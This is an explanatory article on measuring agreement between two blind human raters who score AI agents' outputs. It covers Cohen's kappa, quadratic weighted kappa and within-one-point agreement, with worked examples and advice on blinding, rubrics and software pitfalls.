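# Agreement between two blind human raters of AI agents' work: quadratic weighted kappa and within-one-point agreement

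## What is measured when two people score an AI agent's work?

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same things separately reach the same judgements. Doctors who read the same scans and linguists who label the same sentences have long reported it, and developers of AI agents now do too. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and calling other software. The agent output is what it delivers at the end, which may be a document, a program or a whole conversation.

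When two people score agent outputs on an ordered scale such as 1 to 5, researchers commonly summarize their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa and within-one-point agreement. Quadratic weighted kappa is a later variant of a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960. Within-one-point agreement is the share of outputs on which the two scores differ by at most one point. Both are calculated from the number of outputs that received each pair of scores.

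### Why people score agent outputs

Many agent outputs need no human scorer. If the task is to repair a faulty function, a programmer can write tests in advance, and the repaired function passes or fails them. For *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 129 coding tasks from real sessions between users and coding agents. They note that such tests are not always enough, because an application can contain every operation the tests cover and still lack the controls a user needs to reach them. They also examined the written reasons people gave for preferring one coding output over another. Of these, 58.5% mentioned whether the program had the requested functions, and 33.8% mentioned whether it ran at all. But people also mentioned robustness (26.2%), layout and ease of interaction (13.8%) and the effort of repairing what was wrong (4.6%), which are much harder to write tests for.

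Outside programming, raters often cannot check an agent's work by running it. The agents in *BankerToolBench* (2026), a set of investment banking tasks, deliver Excel and PowerPoint files. The agent in *PsychAgent* (2026) is a counsellor, and its output is the dialogue.

How much two people agree on such work depends heavily on what they are deciding. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, divides the grading of each output into objective checks, such as a computed value, a tolerance or a required field, and pairs of human experts gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 99.8% of the time. The bankers in *BankerToolBench* also graded single criteria as pass or fail, and agreed on 84.6% of them. A score for an output's overall quality leaves more room for judgement than either kind of pass-or-fail check.

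Scores of this kind usually form an ordinal scale, meaning that the numbers have an order but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. Shi and colleagues, for example, used a scale of 0, 1 and 2. The step from 0 to 1 separates inadequate work from work that is at least partly usable, while the step from 1 to 2 separates degrees of usable work. Their rubric, the written description of what each score means, covers eleven dimensions, from code execution to the organisation of displayed information, and each output gets a separate score on each dimension.

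When one person, called a rater, gives an output a 3, the output may be middling, or the rater may be strict, tired or mistaken about what a 3 means. If a second rater scores the same output without seeing the first score, any difference between the two scores has to come from the raters. When two raters consistently give similar scores, Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, infer that they understand the instructions similarly and will keep applying them that way. If the raters don't consistently give similar scores, either someone is wrong or the rubric does not suit the material.

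Shi and colleagues had two raters independently score every output on every dimension and give a written reason for each score. Both raters had a degree in a computing subject and at least two years of software development experience. The team compared the scores and reasons to look for ambiguous wording, revised the rubric, and had the raters score again until their agreement was high.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

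Agreement and reliability are different properties of scores, though people use the words loosely. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* (Gerke, Möller and colleagues, 2018), a commentary for medical researchers, defines agreement as the degree to which scores are identical, and reliability as how well scores distinguish the objects being scored despite measurement error. Expressed as a proportion, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between outputs rather than differences between ratings of the same output.

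Agreement and reliability can differ. Suppose that 100 outputs are all about equally good, and that each rater gives a 4 to 90 of them and a 3 or a 5 to the other ten, but the two raters pick a different ten. They agree on 80 of the 100 outputs, but reliability is nil, because anyone who used these scores to pick out the better outputs would be picking at random. Now suppose that the outputs range from dreadful to excellent and that one rater always scores one point below the other, a steady gap called a severity difference. The raters never give the same score, but they put the outputs in the same order, so a team that only wants to know which output is better can use either rater's scores. If a team ships everything rated 4 or above, however, it would ship different outputs depending on who did the scoring.

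Gerke and colleagues point out that reliability rises when the objects being rated differ more from one another, even if the raters' errors stay the same size. The same two people using the same rubric will therefore look more reliable on a mixed batch of outputs than on a uniform one.

Validity concerns whether the score is right. Suppose an agent builds an expense tracker with a button that exports the month's entries to a spreadsheet. Both raters add a few expenses, check the total and press the button. A file appears, and each rater gives the output a 4. The export always omits the month's last entry, but neither rater opens the file. By the rubric, the output deserves a 2, so the raters agree perfectly but are both wrong. If they rate every program this way, their scores may still separate polished programs from clumsy ones quite consistently. Artstein and Poesio give the example of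 two witnesses to an event who share a prejudice and therefore tell matching but false stories. They treat reliability as necessary for validity, but not as proof of it.

Finding the bug requires evidence that neither rater had. Shi and colleagues had a third person read both raters' scores and reasons, inspect the output directly and then set the reference score. The third person could catch something both raters had missed, but the check was not fully independent because they already knew that two colleagues had found nothing wrong.

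### The first set

In the first set of invented scores, two raters have each scored the same 100 agent outputs from 1 to 5. The agreement table shows how often each pair of scores occurred, with rater 1's scores in the rows and rater 2's in the columns.

| Rater 1 ↓ / Rater 2 → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| **2** | 3 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
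| **3** | 1 | 5 | 14 | 8 | 0 | 28 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 5 | 25 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | 12 | 19 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 100 |

For example, the 8 in the row for 3 and the column for 4 means that rater 1 gave a 3 and rater 2 gave a 4 to eight outputs. Identical scores lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. They total 8 + 10 + 14 + 14 + 10 = 56 outputs, so exact agreement is 56%. The cells directly beside the diagonal hold the one-point differences, 23 above it and 18 below, for a total of 41. The other three outputs have scores two points apart. Within-one agreement includes the exact matches, so it is 56 + 41 = 97 outputs, or 97%.

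There is hardly any severity difference. Rater 1's scores average 3.11 and rater 2's 3.14.

### Agreement by chance and Cohen's kappa

An agreement of 56% is hard to judge on its own, because two raters will sometimes match by chance. According to Artstein and Poesio, how often this happens depends on the number of possible scores and how unevenly the raters use them. Raters who spread their scores evenly and at random will match on half the items if there are two possible scores, on a third if there are three, and on a fifth if there are five. If both raters put 95% of items into one category and 5% into another, they should match by chance on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. Such uneven scoring is fairly common in practice. In *PsychAgent*, two people and an automated judge (an AI model that scores) all gave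 4s or 5s in roughly four out of five of their ratings.

*Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching page from the University of York, gives an example with 100 made-up cases. Observers A and B each answer "yes" for 20 cases, and they agree on 80 of the 100. Observer C always answers "no" and also agrees with A on 80. B and C therefore have the same percentage agreement with A, even though C could have given the same answers without looking at the cases.

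Cohen corrected for chance agreement by estimating it from how often each rater gave each score, then subtracting it from the observed agreement. In the first set, both raters gave a 1 to 12% of the outputs. If their scores were unrelated, they would be expected to agree on a 1 for 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44% of outputs. Expected agreement on each of the other scores is calculated the same way.

| Score | Given by rater 1 | Given by rater 2 | Matches expected by chance | Matches observed |
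|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 1.44 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 3.80 | 10 |
| 3 | 28 | 27 | 7.56 | 14 |
| 4 | 25 | 27 | 6.75 | 14 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 2.25 | 10 |
| **Sum** | 100 | 100 | 21.80 | 56 |

Chance agreement is thus 21.8%. If rater 2's 100 scores were repeatedly shuffled and reassigned to the outputs at random, an average of 21.8 would match rater 1's scores. Real raters don't score this way, but the figure serves as a baseline for the agreement that would remain if the scores carried no information about the outputs. The underlying assumption that the two raters' scores are statistically independent has drawn much criticism.

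Cohen's kappa is agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the first set, this gives a kappa of (0.56 − 0.218) / (1 − 0.218) = 0.342 / 0.782 = 0.44. The raters' agreement was 34.2 percentage points above the chance baseline, out of a possible 78.2. A kappa of 1 means that the raters matched on every output, 0 means that they matched exactly as often as chance would predict, and a negative value means that they matched less often than that. For the York observers, kappa is 0.37 for A and B and 0 for A and C, a difference that percentage agreement could not show.

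Artstein and Poesio compare Cohen's kappa with two coefficients that use other baselines for chance agreement. S assumes that every score is equally likely, and Scott's pi pools the two raters' score distributions into one. On the first set, S is 0.45 and pi is 0.44, so the choice of baseline makes little difference here. It matters more when the raters' scores cluster in one part of the scale or when the two raters use the scale very differently.

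### A near miss counts as a miss

The same 100 pairs of scores yield a within-one-point agreement of 97% and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.44. The raters rarely differed by more than one point, yet their agreement was less than halfway between chance and full agreement.

Nor is this a quirk of invented numbers. *Measurement in Health and Disease* includes a table in which family doctors and health visitors judged the physical health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Their judgements lie at most one step apart for 338 of the patients, which is 92%, and kappa is 0.13. In *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, two raters scored seven mechanisms on a four-point scale. They matched on five and differed by a single point on the other two, and still kappa is only 0.53. (With seven items, one changed score would move it a good deal.)

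Cohen introduced kappa for nominal scales, whose categories have no order, such as types of illness or parts of speech (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999, *Beyond kappa*). Two labels on a nominal scale are either the same or different, with no near misses, so only the diagonal of the table counts as agreement.

Merging neighbouring scores shows how much of the low kappa comes from near misses. If a team counts 4 and 5 in the first set as a pass and lower scores as a fail, the raters agree on 84 outputs, chance agreement is 51.6%, and kappa rises to 0.67. The raters' judgements are the same, but most of the one-point differences now fall within a category and no longer count as disagreements. Kappa for the patients' health ratings also rises, from 0.13 to 0.19 when poor and fair are merged, and to 0.31 when good and excellent are merged too. Merging removes the distinction between a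 4 and a 5, which is why Cohen's later weighted kappa keeps all the scores and gives partial credit when two scores are close.

Unweighted kappa treats a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5, although 41 of the 44 disagreements in the first set are of only one point. Swapping some of rater 2's scores shows the effect. In the first set, four outputs have a 1 from rater 1 and a 2 from rater 2, and five have a 4 from rater 1 and a 5 from rater 2. If we swap rater 2's scores between the first four outputs and four of the other five, four outputs have a 1 and a 5, the widest gap the scale allows, and four have a 4 and a 2. Within-one-point agreement drops from 97% to 89%, but kappa stays at 0.44 because the raters still agree exactly on 56 outputs and each rater has still given every score as often as before.

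## How should blind scoring be arranged?

Agreement between two raters is evidence about a rubric only if each rater scored independently. Suppose rater 2 in the first set could see rater 1's scores and moved each differing score one point closer to rater 1's. Exact agreement would rise from 56% to 97% and Cohen's kappa from 0.44 to 0.96, although neither rater would know anything more about the outputs.

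To get meaningful figures, a team therefore chooses the outputs, removes signs of which system made them, shuffles them, writes a description for each score and trains the raters on practice items, in that order. The raters then score separately, and they discuss their differences only after the team has computed agreement.

A rater can be blind to which system produced an output, the other rater's score, the result the team expects and an automated judge's verdict. Being blind to one of these does not make a rater blind to the others. For example, a colleague who helped build a new agent may score files with no names on them and still know that the team expects the shorter reports to win.

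### Choosing, disguising and shuffling the outputs

Agreement depends partly on which outputs the team picks. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had five experts score answers from ChatInvent, an agent that helps researchers at the drug company AstraZeneca design molecules and plan how to make them. From 100 test questions they drew 30 that covered every category and level of formality. They took extra questions that needed several tools, where they expected an automated judge to match people less well. The agreement figure from such a sample applies to harder work than usual. A team could also raise its figure by picking only very good and very bad outputs, which are easy to tell apart. Either choice is defensible if the team makes it before scoring starts and reports it. Dropping confusing outputs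 after scoring is not defensible, because those outputs test the rubric.

Next the team removes anything that identifies the system, such as its name in the text, a logo, the file name, the author field in a document's properties or a habitual greeting. It should not change the work itself. Converting every report to the same file format is usually harmless, but tidying one system's headings may improve its score.

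Clinical trials provide good evidence that blinding is worth the trouble, because in some of them blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) pooled 21 such trials. Assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect, by 36% on average. They could still agree with the blinded assessors about most patients, because misjudging a few was enough to produce the bias. High agreement therefore doesn't show that raters were unbiased by knowing which system did the work. Two unblinded raters who favour the same system may even agree more than two blind raters.

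Labels also sway people who read AI-written text. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2025), Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues showed people texts by humans and by language models. People could not tell the two apart without labels, but they strongly preferred texts labeled "human generated", even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

Removing names may not be enough to keep scoring blind, and the labels that replace them may also need to be assigned at random. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, tested EvalAgent, a system that writes a plan and a program for evaluating another AI agent. Three experts who had not helped build EvalAgent compared its work with a baseline system's on 40 evaluation jobs. They did not know which system had produced which work, and the team randomly assigned the labels A and B. The experts preferred EvalAgent's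 work in 79.5% of comparisons.

The two systems' work looked very different, however. In a comparison across 20 agents, EvalAgent's plans averaged 134 lines and its programs 289, while the baseline's averaged 584 and 1,902. An expert who had worked through a few pairs could probably recognise the two styles. Under the rubric, a plan could also win by being at least 50 lines shorter than an equally complete one. An expert might well have guessed from this preference for brevity which system the team had built. Padding the short plans or cutting the long ones would hide the difference in length, but it would also change the work under review.

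A team can check how well the disguise worked by asking the raters, after the last score, to guess which output in each pair came from the new system. Over 40 pairs, pure guessing yields about 20 right answers, and gives 27 or more only about 2% of the time. But a high count does not prove that the disguise failed, because raters who assume the new system is better will pick the output they think is better, and will be right whenever the new system produced it.

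Each rater should score the outputs in their own random order, because people tire over many hours of scoring and may become stricter or more lenient. Zhou and colleagues' experts spent an average of 68 minutes on each pair, or about 45 hours per person. If all of one system's outputs come first, a change in strictness looks like a difference in quality. If two raters work through the same queue and both grow stricter towards the end, their scores will agree partly because of each output's place in the queue.

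### Writing a description for each score

The rubric should describe every score, not only the ends of the scale, because raters mostly disagree between neighbouring scores, as in the first set.

In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) used a scale from 1 to 4 to score replies from chatbots that middle-school teachers had configured for their classes. For responsiveness, a 3 means the reply deals with the main request but misses an important detail, a required part or the requested format, while a 4 means it omits nothing meaningful. A rater can check this against the request. For persona, the character and tone the teacher asked for, a 3 requires "major evidence" of the persona and a 4 requires all of it. If the persona is playful, for example, the rater has to decide how playful a reply must be to earn a 4. When the researchers first compared human scores with an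 automated judge's, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.90 for responsiveness and 0.60 for persona.

The scores must also run in order from worse to better. Granqvist and colleagues' experts rated whether ChatInvent had stayed within its intended role as "below target", "on target" or "above target". If one expert marks an answer as below target and another marks it as above, both think that the agent failed, but a weighted kappa that treats the options as three steps on a scale counts this as the widest possible disagreement. If the second expert had chosen "on target", the two would disagree about whether the agent had failed at all, but the same kappa would count a smaller disagreement.

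Granqvist and colleagues point out that an ordinally weighted kappa is not strictly appropriate here. In their later analysis they merged "below" and "above" into a single failing score, which restores an order. The experts had also read the options differently, with one marking 1 of 30 answers as below target and another marking 13. This dimension had the lowest agreement of the four. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected coefficient for three or more raters, was 0.63 for completeness but between 0.12 and 0.27 for the other three dimensions, and a single figure for the whole rubric would have hidden this difference.

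The near-total agreement on the pass-or-fail checks in *MKA* shows how much a rubric can reduce the judgement left to raters. Three experts, blind to which model had made the file, checked one output for each of 50 tasks against a list of criteria and wrote a reason for every verdict. Fleiss' kappa was 0.996. About 70% of the verdicts were passes, so chance agreement was only about 58%, and a lopsided mix of verdicts cannot explain the result.

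The selection of criteria may have raised agreement a little. *MKA* used only the criteria that it had weighted 3 or more out of 5, slightly over half of those in the benchmark, which left out many minor checks. But it also trimmed redundant criteria that strong outputs had passed, which probably removed some easy matches.

The raters agreed mainly because of how the criteria were worded. Each criterion states the value, tolerance or property to look for, and the team attributes the agreement to these objective, factual checks. An expert had already spent three to eight hours on each task, gathering the files, solving it and writing the rubric. The raters only had to check whether the file contained the answer that expert had decided was right. Their agreement shows that the criteria were clear, but it gives little idea of how well they would agree on a score from 1 to 5 for the whole report.

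### Training the raters

Practice items let raters try out the descriptions before their scores count. Zhou and colleagues trained their three experts for two hours, with five practice comparisons and a calibration round. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether a web-browsing agent had completed its task. The raters started with ten recorded sessions for which the researchers had already settled the right verdicts.

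Raters who practice on items with settled verdicts learn to apply the rubric as its writers intended. If they compare practice scores only with each other, they may converge on a different reading. Either way, the team should write any ruling it makes during training into the rubric. If the raters agree only in conversation that a missing chart always loses a point, a later team using the same rubric will not know this, and the published agreement will not apply to that team's scores. Practice items should be left out of the reported figures because the raters have already learned how to score them.

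Training can also reveal a rating question that people cannot answer consistently. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two raters checked the test questions in a study of coding agents. In a pilot, they agreed so poorly on whether a test question was over-specified that the team dropped that rating item. Even in the final round, they agreed only 74.4% of the time on whether an answer needed exact literal detail, with a kappa of 0.44.

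After training, Zhou and colleagues' experts reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.923 across five dimensions pooled together. They agreed perfectly on which evaluation used more relevant measures and least well on which program followed its plan more faithfully (0.700), but they disagreed about the overall winner in 8 of the 40 pairs. The published agreement rates imply that they split on only about eight of their 200 decisions on single dimensions, so nearly every split must have fallen on a different pair and changed its winner. A team that cares about the winner should therefore report agreement on the winner as well.

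### Scoring separately

During scoring, the raters should work in separate files and not discuss the outputs. If one of them asks what a description means, the organiser should send the answer to both so that they keep using the same rubric.

Xu and colleagues' study is a good example of the basic design. It tested how much of what happens during a coding task can be learned from the agent's reports to its user. An AI model answered 405 questions twice, once after reading only the reports and once after reading the full record of the work. Two raters scored all 810 answers as correct, partly correct or wrong, without knowing what the model had read. They gave the same score to 88.8% of the answers. Kappa was 0.783 and weighted kappa was 0.851, though Xu and colleagues do not say where they report it whether the weights were linear or quadratic.

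Hiding the condition prevented the raters from simply marking down every answer that came from the reports alone, but raters can still guess the condition when the quality of the answers differs greatly between conditions. In the main experiment, the model recovered 52% of the information from the reports and 93% from the full record, so a rater who saw the answer "unknown" could make a fair guess that it came from the reports.

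Some disagreement between raters comes from inconsistency within each rater. To measure it, Granqvist and colleagues placed five repeated questions among the 30. The five experts gave the same score both times in 82% of cases on average, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. A rater who changes their own score nearly one time in five will not always match a colleague, however clear the rubric. Five repeats per person is a small sample, and experts who remembered an answer may have copied their earlier score, so their true consistency could be lower.

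Rosset and colleagues measured the effect of showing raters an automated judge's assessment. At least two people watched each of 106 recorded browser sessions and decided, blind to the judge, whether the agent had succeeded. They then saw the judge's verdict and rubric scores, and said whether they agreed. The results before and after seeing the judge's assessment can be compared directly for the 103 sessions with exactly two raters. The chance agreement in the table was calculated from the published agreement and kappa.

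| | Before seeing the judge's verdict | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters gave the same verdict | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Chance agreement | about 53% | about 63% |
| Kappa between the raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |

After raters saw the judge's verdict, the number of disagreements fell from 21 to 18, which Rosset and colleagues describe as a slight improvement, but kappa also fell. Of the 34 verdicts that raters changed, 31 went from success to failure. If the two raters passed sessions equally often, each passed about 39% before seeing the judge's verdict and about 25% afterwards. Two raters who both fail three sessions out of four match more often by chance. Kappa fell because chance agreement rose by about ten percentage points and actual agreement rose by only three.

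The raters may well have been more accurate the second time. One of them said they had at first given an agent too much credit, and noticed only after reading the judge's reasons that the agent had found a list of neighbourhood maps but never passed it on to the user. But once both raters have read the same explanation, their scores are no longer independent, so only the figures from before they read it describe how well people agree.

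The effect on the judge's results was much larger. Its kappa with the human verdicts was 0.39 when people had judged blind and 0.63 when they had seen its verdict. The study's main figure, 0.58, uses the later verdicts. The judge had some influence even on the blind stage, because the raters worked from a list of criteria it had written.

### Computing agreement before discussing it

Agreement computed after the raters have discussed and settled their differences is not evidence about the rubric or the raters. In the first set, the raters gave different scores to 44 outputs. If they meet and settle every one, exact agreement becomes 100% and kappa becomes 1, but two raters who had scored at random would get the same result. Settling only some of the differences also distorts the figures. If the raters settle only the three outputs on which they were two points apart, within-one-point agreement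 rises from 97% to 100%.

The team should save the original scores and compute agreement from them before letting the raters talk. In a separate part of their study, Riahi and colleagues had two analysts sort the teachers' instructions into categories. The analysts worked independently, discussed their differences, revised the categories, sorted the instructions again and discussed any remaining disagreements. Riahi and colleagues published no agreement figure for this work because, they said, the method aimed at consensus. They could have calculated one from the sorting the analysts did before their first discussion.

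Discussion is still useful because it shows why scores differed. Suppose one rater opens the exported file from the earlier expense tracker example, sees that the last entry is missing, and gives a 2, while the other doesn't open it and gives a 4. The average, 3, would be wrong. A short conversation would reveal the fault, and both would settle on 2. If both raters had seen the fault but disagreed about how serious it was, the rubric would need a clearer rule, unless it deliberately leaves such matters to taste. In that case, an average may be the fairest summary.

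To settle differences between raters, Xu and colleagues averaged the two scores without seeking a consensus, which suits a study that needs the average quality of many answers. Zhou and colleagues took the majority view of their three experts. Granqvist and colleagues did the same with five, and used the lower score in a tie. Discussion is better at finding outright mistakes, but raters may defer to a more senior or confident colleague. Having a third person set the final score, as Shi and colleagues did, reduces that pressure. Whichever method a team chooses, the final scores do not replace the agreement figure calculated before differences were settled.

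### Testing a revised rubric on new outputs

Discussion often leads to a better rubric, but to show that the new version works, a team needs outputs that played no part in the revision. Riahi and colleagues compared human scores with an automated judge's on 58 chatbot replies, each scored on four criteria. They rewrote the rubric and the judge's instructions where agreement was low, then scored the same 58 replies again. Quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.806 to 0.883 overall and from 0.604 to 0.832 on the persona criterion.

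Exact matches rose by 14 among the 232 pairs of scores, and 11 of the 14 were on persona. The new wording may have been a real improvement, but the researchers wrote it after seeing the same replies, so it probably suited those replies better than it would suit others. They had also reviewed the judge's scores and the reasons for each one, so they were no longer blind in the second round. The same problems arise when both raters are people, since each remembers what the other said about a particular output.

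Repeating the cycle until agreement looks good adds another bias, even if every round uses new outputs. Suppose two raters would match on 70% of outputs in the long run, and their team has them score 50 new outputs per round and stops once they match on at least 80%. If neither the rubric nor the raters improve, they still have about an 8% chance of reaching 80% in any one round, and about a 34% chance (1 − 0.92⁵) of reaching it at least once in five rounds. The team would then publish a figure at least ten percentage points too high.

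The remedy is to stop revising, draw outputs that nobody has yet discussed, score them once and report the result whatever it is. Riahi and colleagues could have done this, because they had used only 58 of their 290 replies for the comparison. Xu and colleagues kept 120 questions from their pilot in the final set of 405 and acknowledge that these are not an independent replication. The 570 answers to the other 285 questions would have made a sample independent of the pilot.

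## How is quadratic weighted kappa calculated?

To give partial credit for near misses, Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, assigned every possible pair of scores a weight for how serious the disagreement is. The formula still corrects for chance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

The observed figure is the average weight over the pairs of scores the raters gave. The expected figure is what that average would be if the two raters' scores were unrelated. If every match has a weight of 0 and every mismatch a weight of 1, the formula gives unweighted kappa. In the first set, the raters disagreed on 44% of outputs, compared with 78.2% expected by chance, so kappa is 1 − 0.44/0.782 ≈ 0.44, the same value as before.

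Cohen left the choice of weights to the researcher, and some choices lower kappa. The psych R package's help page, *Find Cohen's kappa and weighted kappa coefficients for correlation of two raters*, reproduces one of his examples, which has three categories. The weights are 1 for confusing the first with the second, 3 for the first with the third, and 6 for the second with the third. Kappa is 0.49 without weights and 0.35 with them, because the raters made the most heavily weighted mistake in 8% of cases, nearly the 9% expected by chance.

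Quadratic weights follow a fixed rule. The weight is the square of the distance between the two scores, divided by the square of the widest distance the scale allows. On a scale from 1 to 5 the widest distance is 4, so the weights for differences of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points are 0, 1/16, 4/16, 9/16 and 1. (Linear weights, the usual alternative, would be 0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 1.)

Dividing every weight by 16 doesn't change kappa, because the 16 appears in both the observed disagreement and the disagreement expected by chance, and cancels. Quadratic weighted kappa is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared difference between the two raters' scores to the mean squared difference expected by chance.

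### The first set, step by step

The observed disagreement averages 0.53 per output. The 56 exact matches add nothing, the 41 one-point differences add 1 each, and the three two-point differences add 4 each, for a total of 53 across 100 outputs.

The part expected by chance uses the same products as unweighted kappa, but for all 25 cells of the agreement table instead of only the diagonal. For example, the product for a 1 from rater 1 and a 5 from rater 2 is 0.12 × 0.15 = 1.8% of outputs. Adding the products for cells with the same distance gives the expected numbers below.

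| Difference in points | Squared | Outputs observed | Adds to observed total | Outputs expected by chance | Adds to expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 21.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 41 | 41 | 37.51 | 37.51 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 25.00 | 100.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 12.09 | 108.81 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 3.60 | 57.60 |
| **Sum** | | 100 | 53 | 100 | 303.92 |

The mean squared difference expected by chance is 303.92/100, or 3.04, and quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 0.53/3.04 = 0.83.

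*Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval and Ratio Data*, a chapter of the statistician Kilem Gwet's handbook, gives a way to picture the 3.04. Pairing each of rater 1's 100 scores with each of rater 2's 100 scores makes 10,000 pairs, only 100 of which belong to the same output. The mean squared difference over all 10,000 pairs is 3.04. Kappa thus compares how far apart the raters are on the same output with how far apart they would be if each were scoring an output picked at random.

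One-point differences are slightly more common in the first set than chance predicts. The raters do better than chance almost entirely because their scores rarely differ by two or more points. Chance predicts about 41 outputs with differences that large, which would contribute 266 of the expected squared-difference total of 304. The raters had three such outputs.

The earlier swap of some of rater 2's scores left four outputs with a 1 from one rater and a 5 from the other. It did not change unweighted kappa, but it lowered quadratic weighted kappa from 0.83 to 0.59, because the sum of squared differences rose from 53 to 125 while the sum expected by chance stayed the same.

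Some publications and programs count agreement instead of disagreement. The weights on a five-point scale are then 1, 15/16, 12/16, 7/16 and 0, and weighted agreement replaces exact agreement in the formula for unweighted kappa. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) uses this form. For the first set, observed weighted agreement is 96.7% and chance weighted agreement is 81.0%, which again gives a kappa of 0.83.

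These percentages are easy to misread. The statistics program Stata prints the weighted figure under the plain heading "Agreement". In an example from Stata's *kappa* manual page, two radiologists classified 85 breast X-rays on a four-step scale from normal to cancer. With quadratic weights, the "agreement" is 94.8%, but the radiologists gave the same reading for only 63.5% of the X-rays. Stata reports this exact agreement when the command is run without weights.

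### A shortcut from means, variances and covariance

The same kappa can be calculated without an agreement table, from each rater's mean score, the variance of each rater's scores and the covariance between them. A rater's variance is the average squared difference between their scores and their mean. The covariance is calculated by subtracting each rater's mean from their score for an output, multiplying the two results, and averaging these products over all outputs. It is positive when the raters tend to score the same outputs above their own averages.

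The derivation starts from a standard rule about differences. For any two lists of paired scores,

mean squared difference = variance 1 + variance 2 − 2 × covariance + (mean 1 − mean 2)²

If the scores are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the rest stays the same. The value expected by chance is therefore

chance value = variance 1 + variance 2 + (mean 1 − mean 2)²

The observed value is smaller than the chance value by exactly twice the covariance. Putting both into 1 − observed/chance leaves

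quadratic weighted kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance 1 + variance 2 + (mean 1 − mean 2)²)

In the first set, the means are 3.11 and 3.14, and the variances are 1.518 and 1.520. Multiplying the two scores for each output and averaging the products gives 11.02. Subtracting the product of the means, 3.11 × 3.14 = 9.765, leaves a covariance of 1.255. The numerator is 2.509 and the denominator is 1.518 + 1.520 + 0.0009 = 3.039, so kappa is 0.83, as expected. The denominator matches the 3.04 from the long calculation.

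RSMTool is a program for checking automated scoring of test answers. Its documentation, *Evaluation Metrics*, defines quadratic weighted kappa with this shortcut, using variances and a covariance averaged over all N outputs. Many statistics programs divide by N − 1 instead, which barely changes kappa with 100 outputs but can change it noticeably with a handful. If one rater gives three outputs 1, 2 and 3 and the other gives them 2, 3 and 4, kappa is 0.57 with N and 0.67 with N − 1.

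Mixing the two divisors is worse. By default, NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, divides variances by N and covariances by N − 1. A team that used both defaults would get a kappa of 1.01 instead of 1 for two identical lists of 100 varied scores.

### Zero, negative and undefined values

Quadratic weighted kappa lies between −1 and 1, and it reaches 1 only if the raters gave every output the same score. At 0, the mean squared difference between the two raters' scores is what it would be if the scores were paired at random. A value near 0 from careful raters is worth checking for a clerical error. Each rater should score the outputs in their own random order, and kappa will usually be close to 0 if someone then pastes the two lists side by side without matching them by output.

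A negative value means that the scores for the same output are further apart than chance predicts. The minimum, −1, requires mirror-image scores, such as when rater 1 gives half the outputs a 1 and the other half a 5, while rater 2 does the opposite. A strongly negative value often means that one rater read the scale in reverse.

Total disagreement can also give a kappa of 0 rather than −1. If rater 1 gives every output a 1 and rater 2 gives every output a 5, the mean squared difference is 16. Shuffling the scores would not change it, so the chance value is also 16 and kappa is 0. Kappa is also 0 whenever one rater gives every output the same score and the other's scores vary. For example, if rater 1 gives all 100 outputs a 4 and rater 2 gives 99 of them a 4 and one a 5, kappa is 0 even though they agree on 99% of outputs.

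If rater 2 had given the last output a 4 as well, kappa would be undefined, because the observed and expected disagreement would both be 0. The *cohen_kappa_score* function in scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, then returns "NaN" (not a number) with a warning. Since version 1.9, the user can choose a number for it to return instead. It is better to report that kappa is undefined and that exact agreement was 100% than to fill in a 1, which would imply that the raters had successfully told outputs apart when both gave every output a 4.

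### When software measures distance by position

Two programs can return different kappas for the same scores, so it is useful to test software on a small example. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, 2023) gives one in which one rater scores three essays 1, 2 and 4, and the other scores them 2, 1 and 4. The mean squared difference is 2/3, the chance value is 28/9, and kappa is 0.79 (the paper prints 0.78). If both raters give the last essay a 3 instead, the chance value falls to 4/3 and kappa falls to 0.50.

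Doewes and colleagues present this as an effect of the rating scale, but some software returns 0.50 for both sets of scores. Nobody gave a 3 in the first set, so the software renumbers the scores that do occur, 1, 2 and 4, as 1, 2 and 3 before calculating distances. It therefore treats a 2 and a 4 as one point apart.

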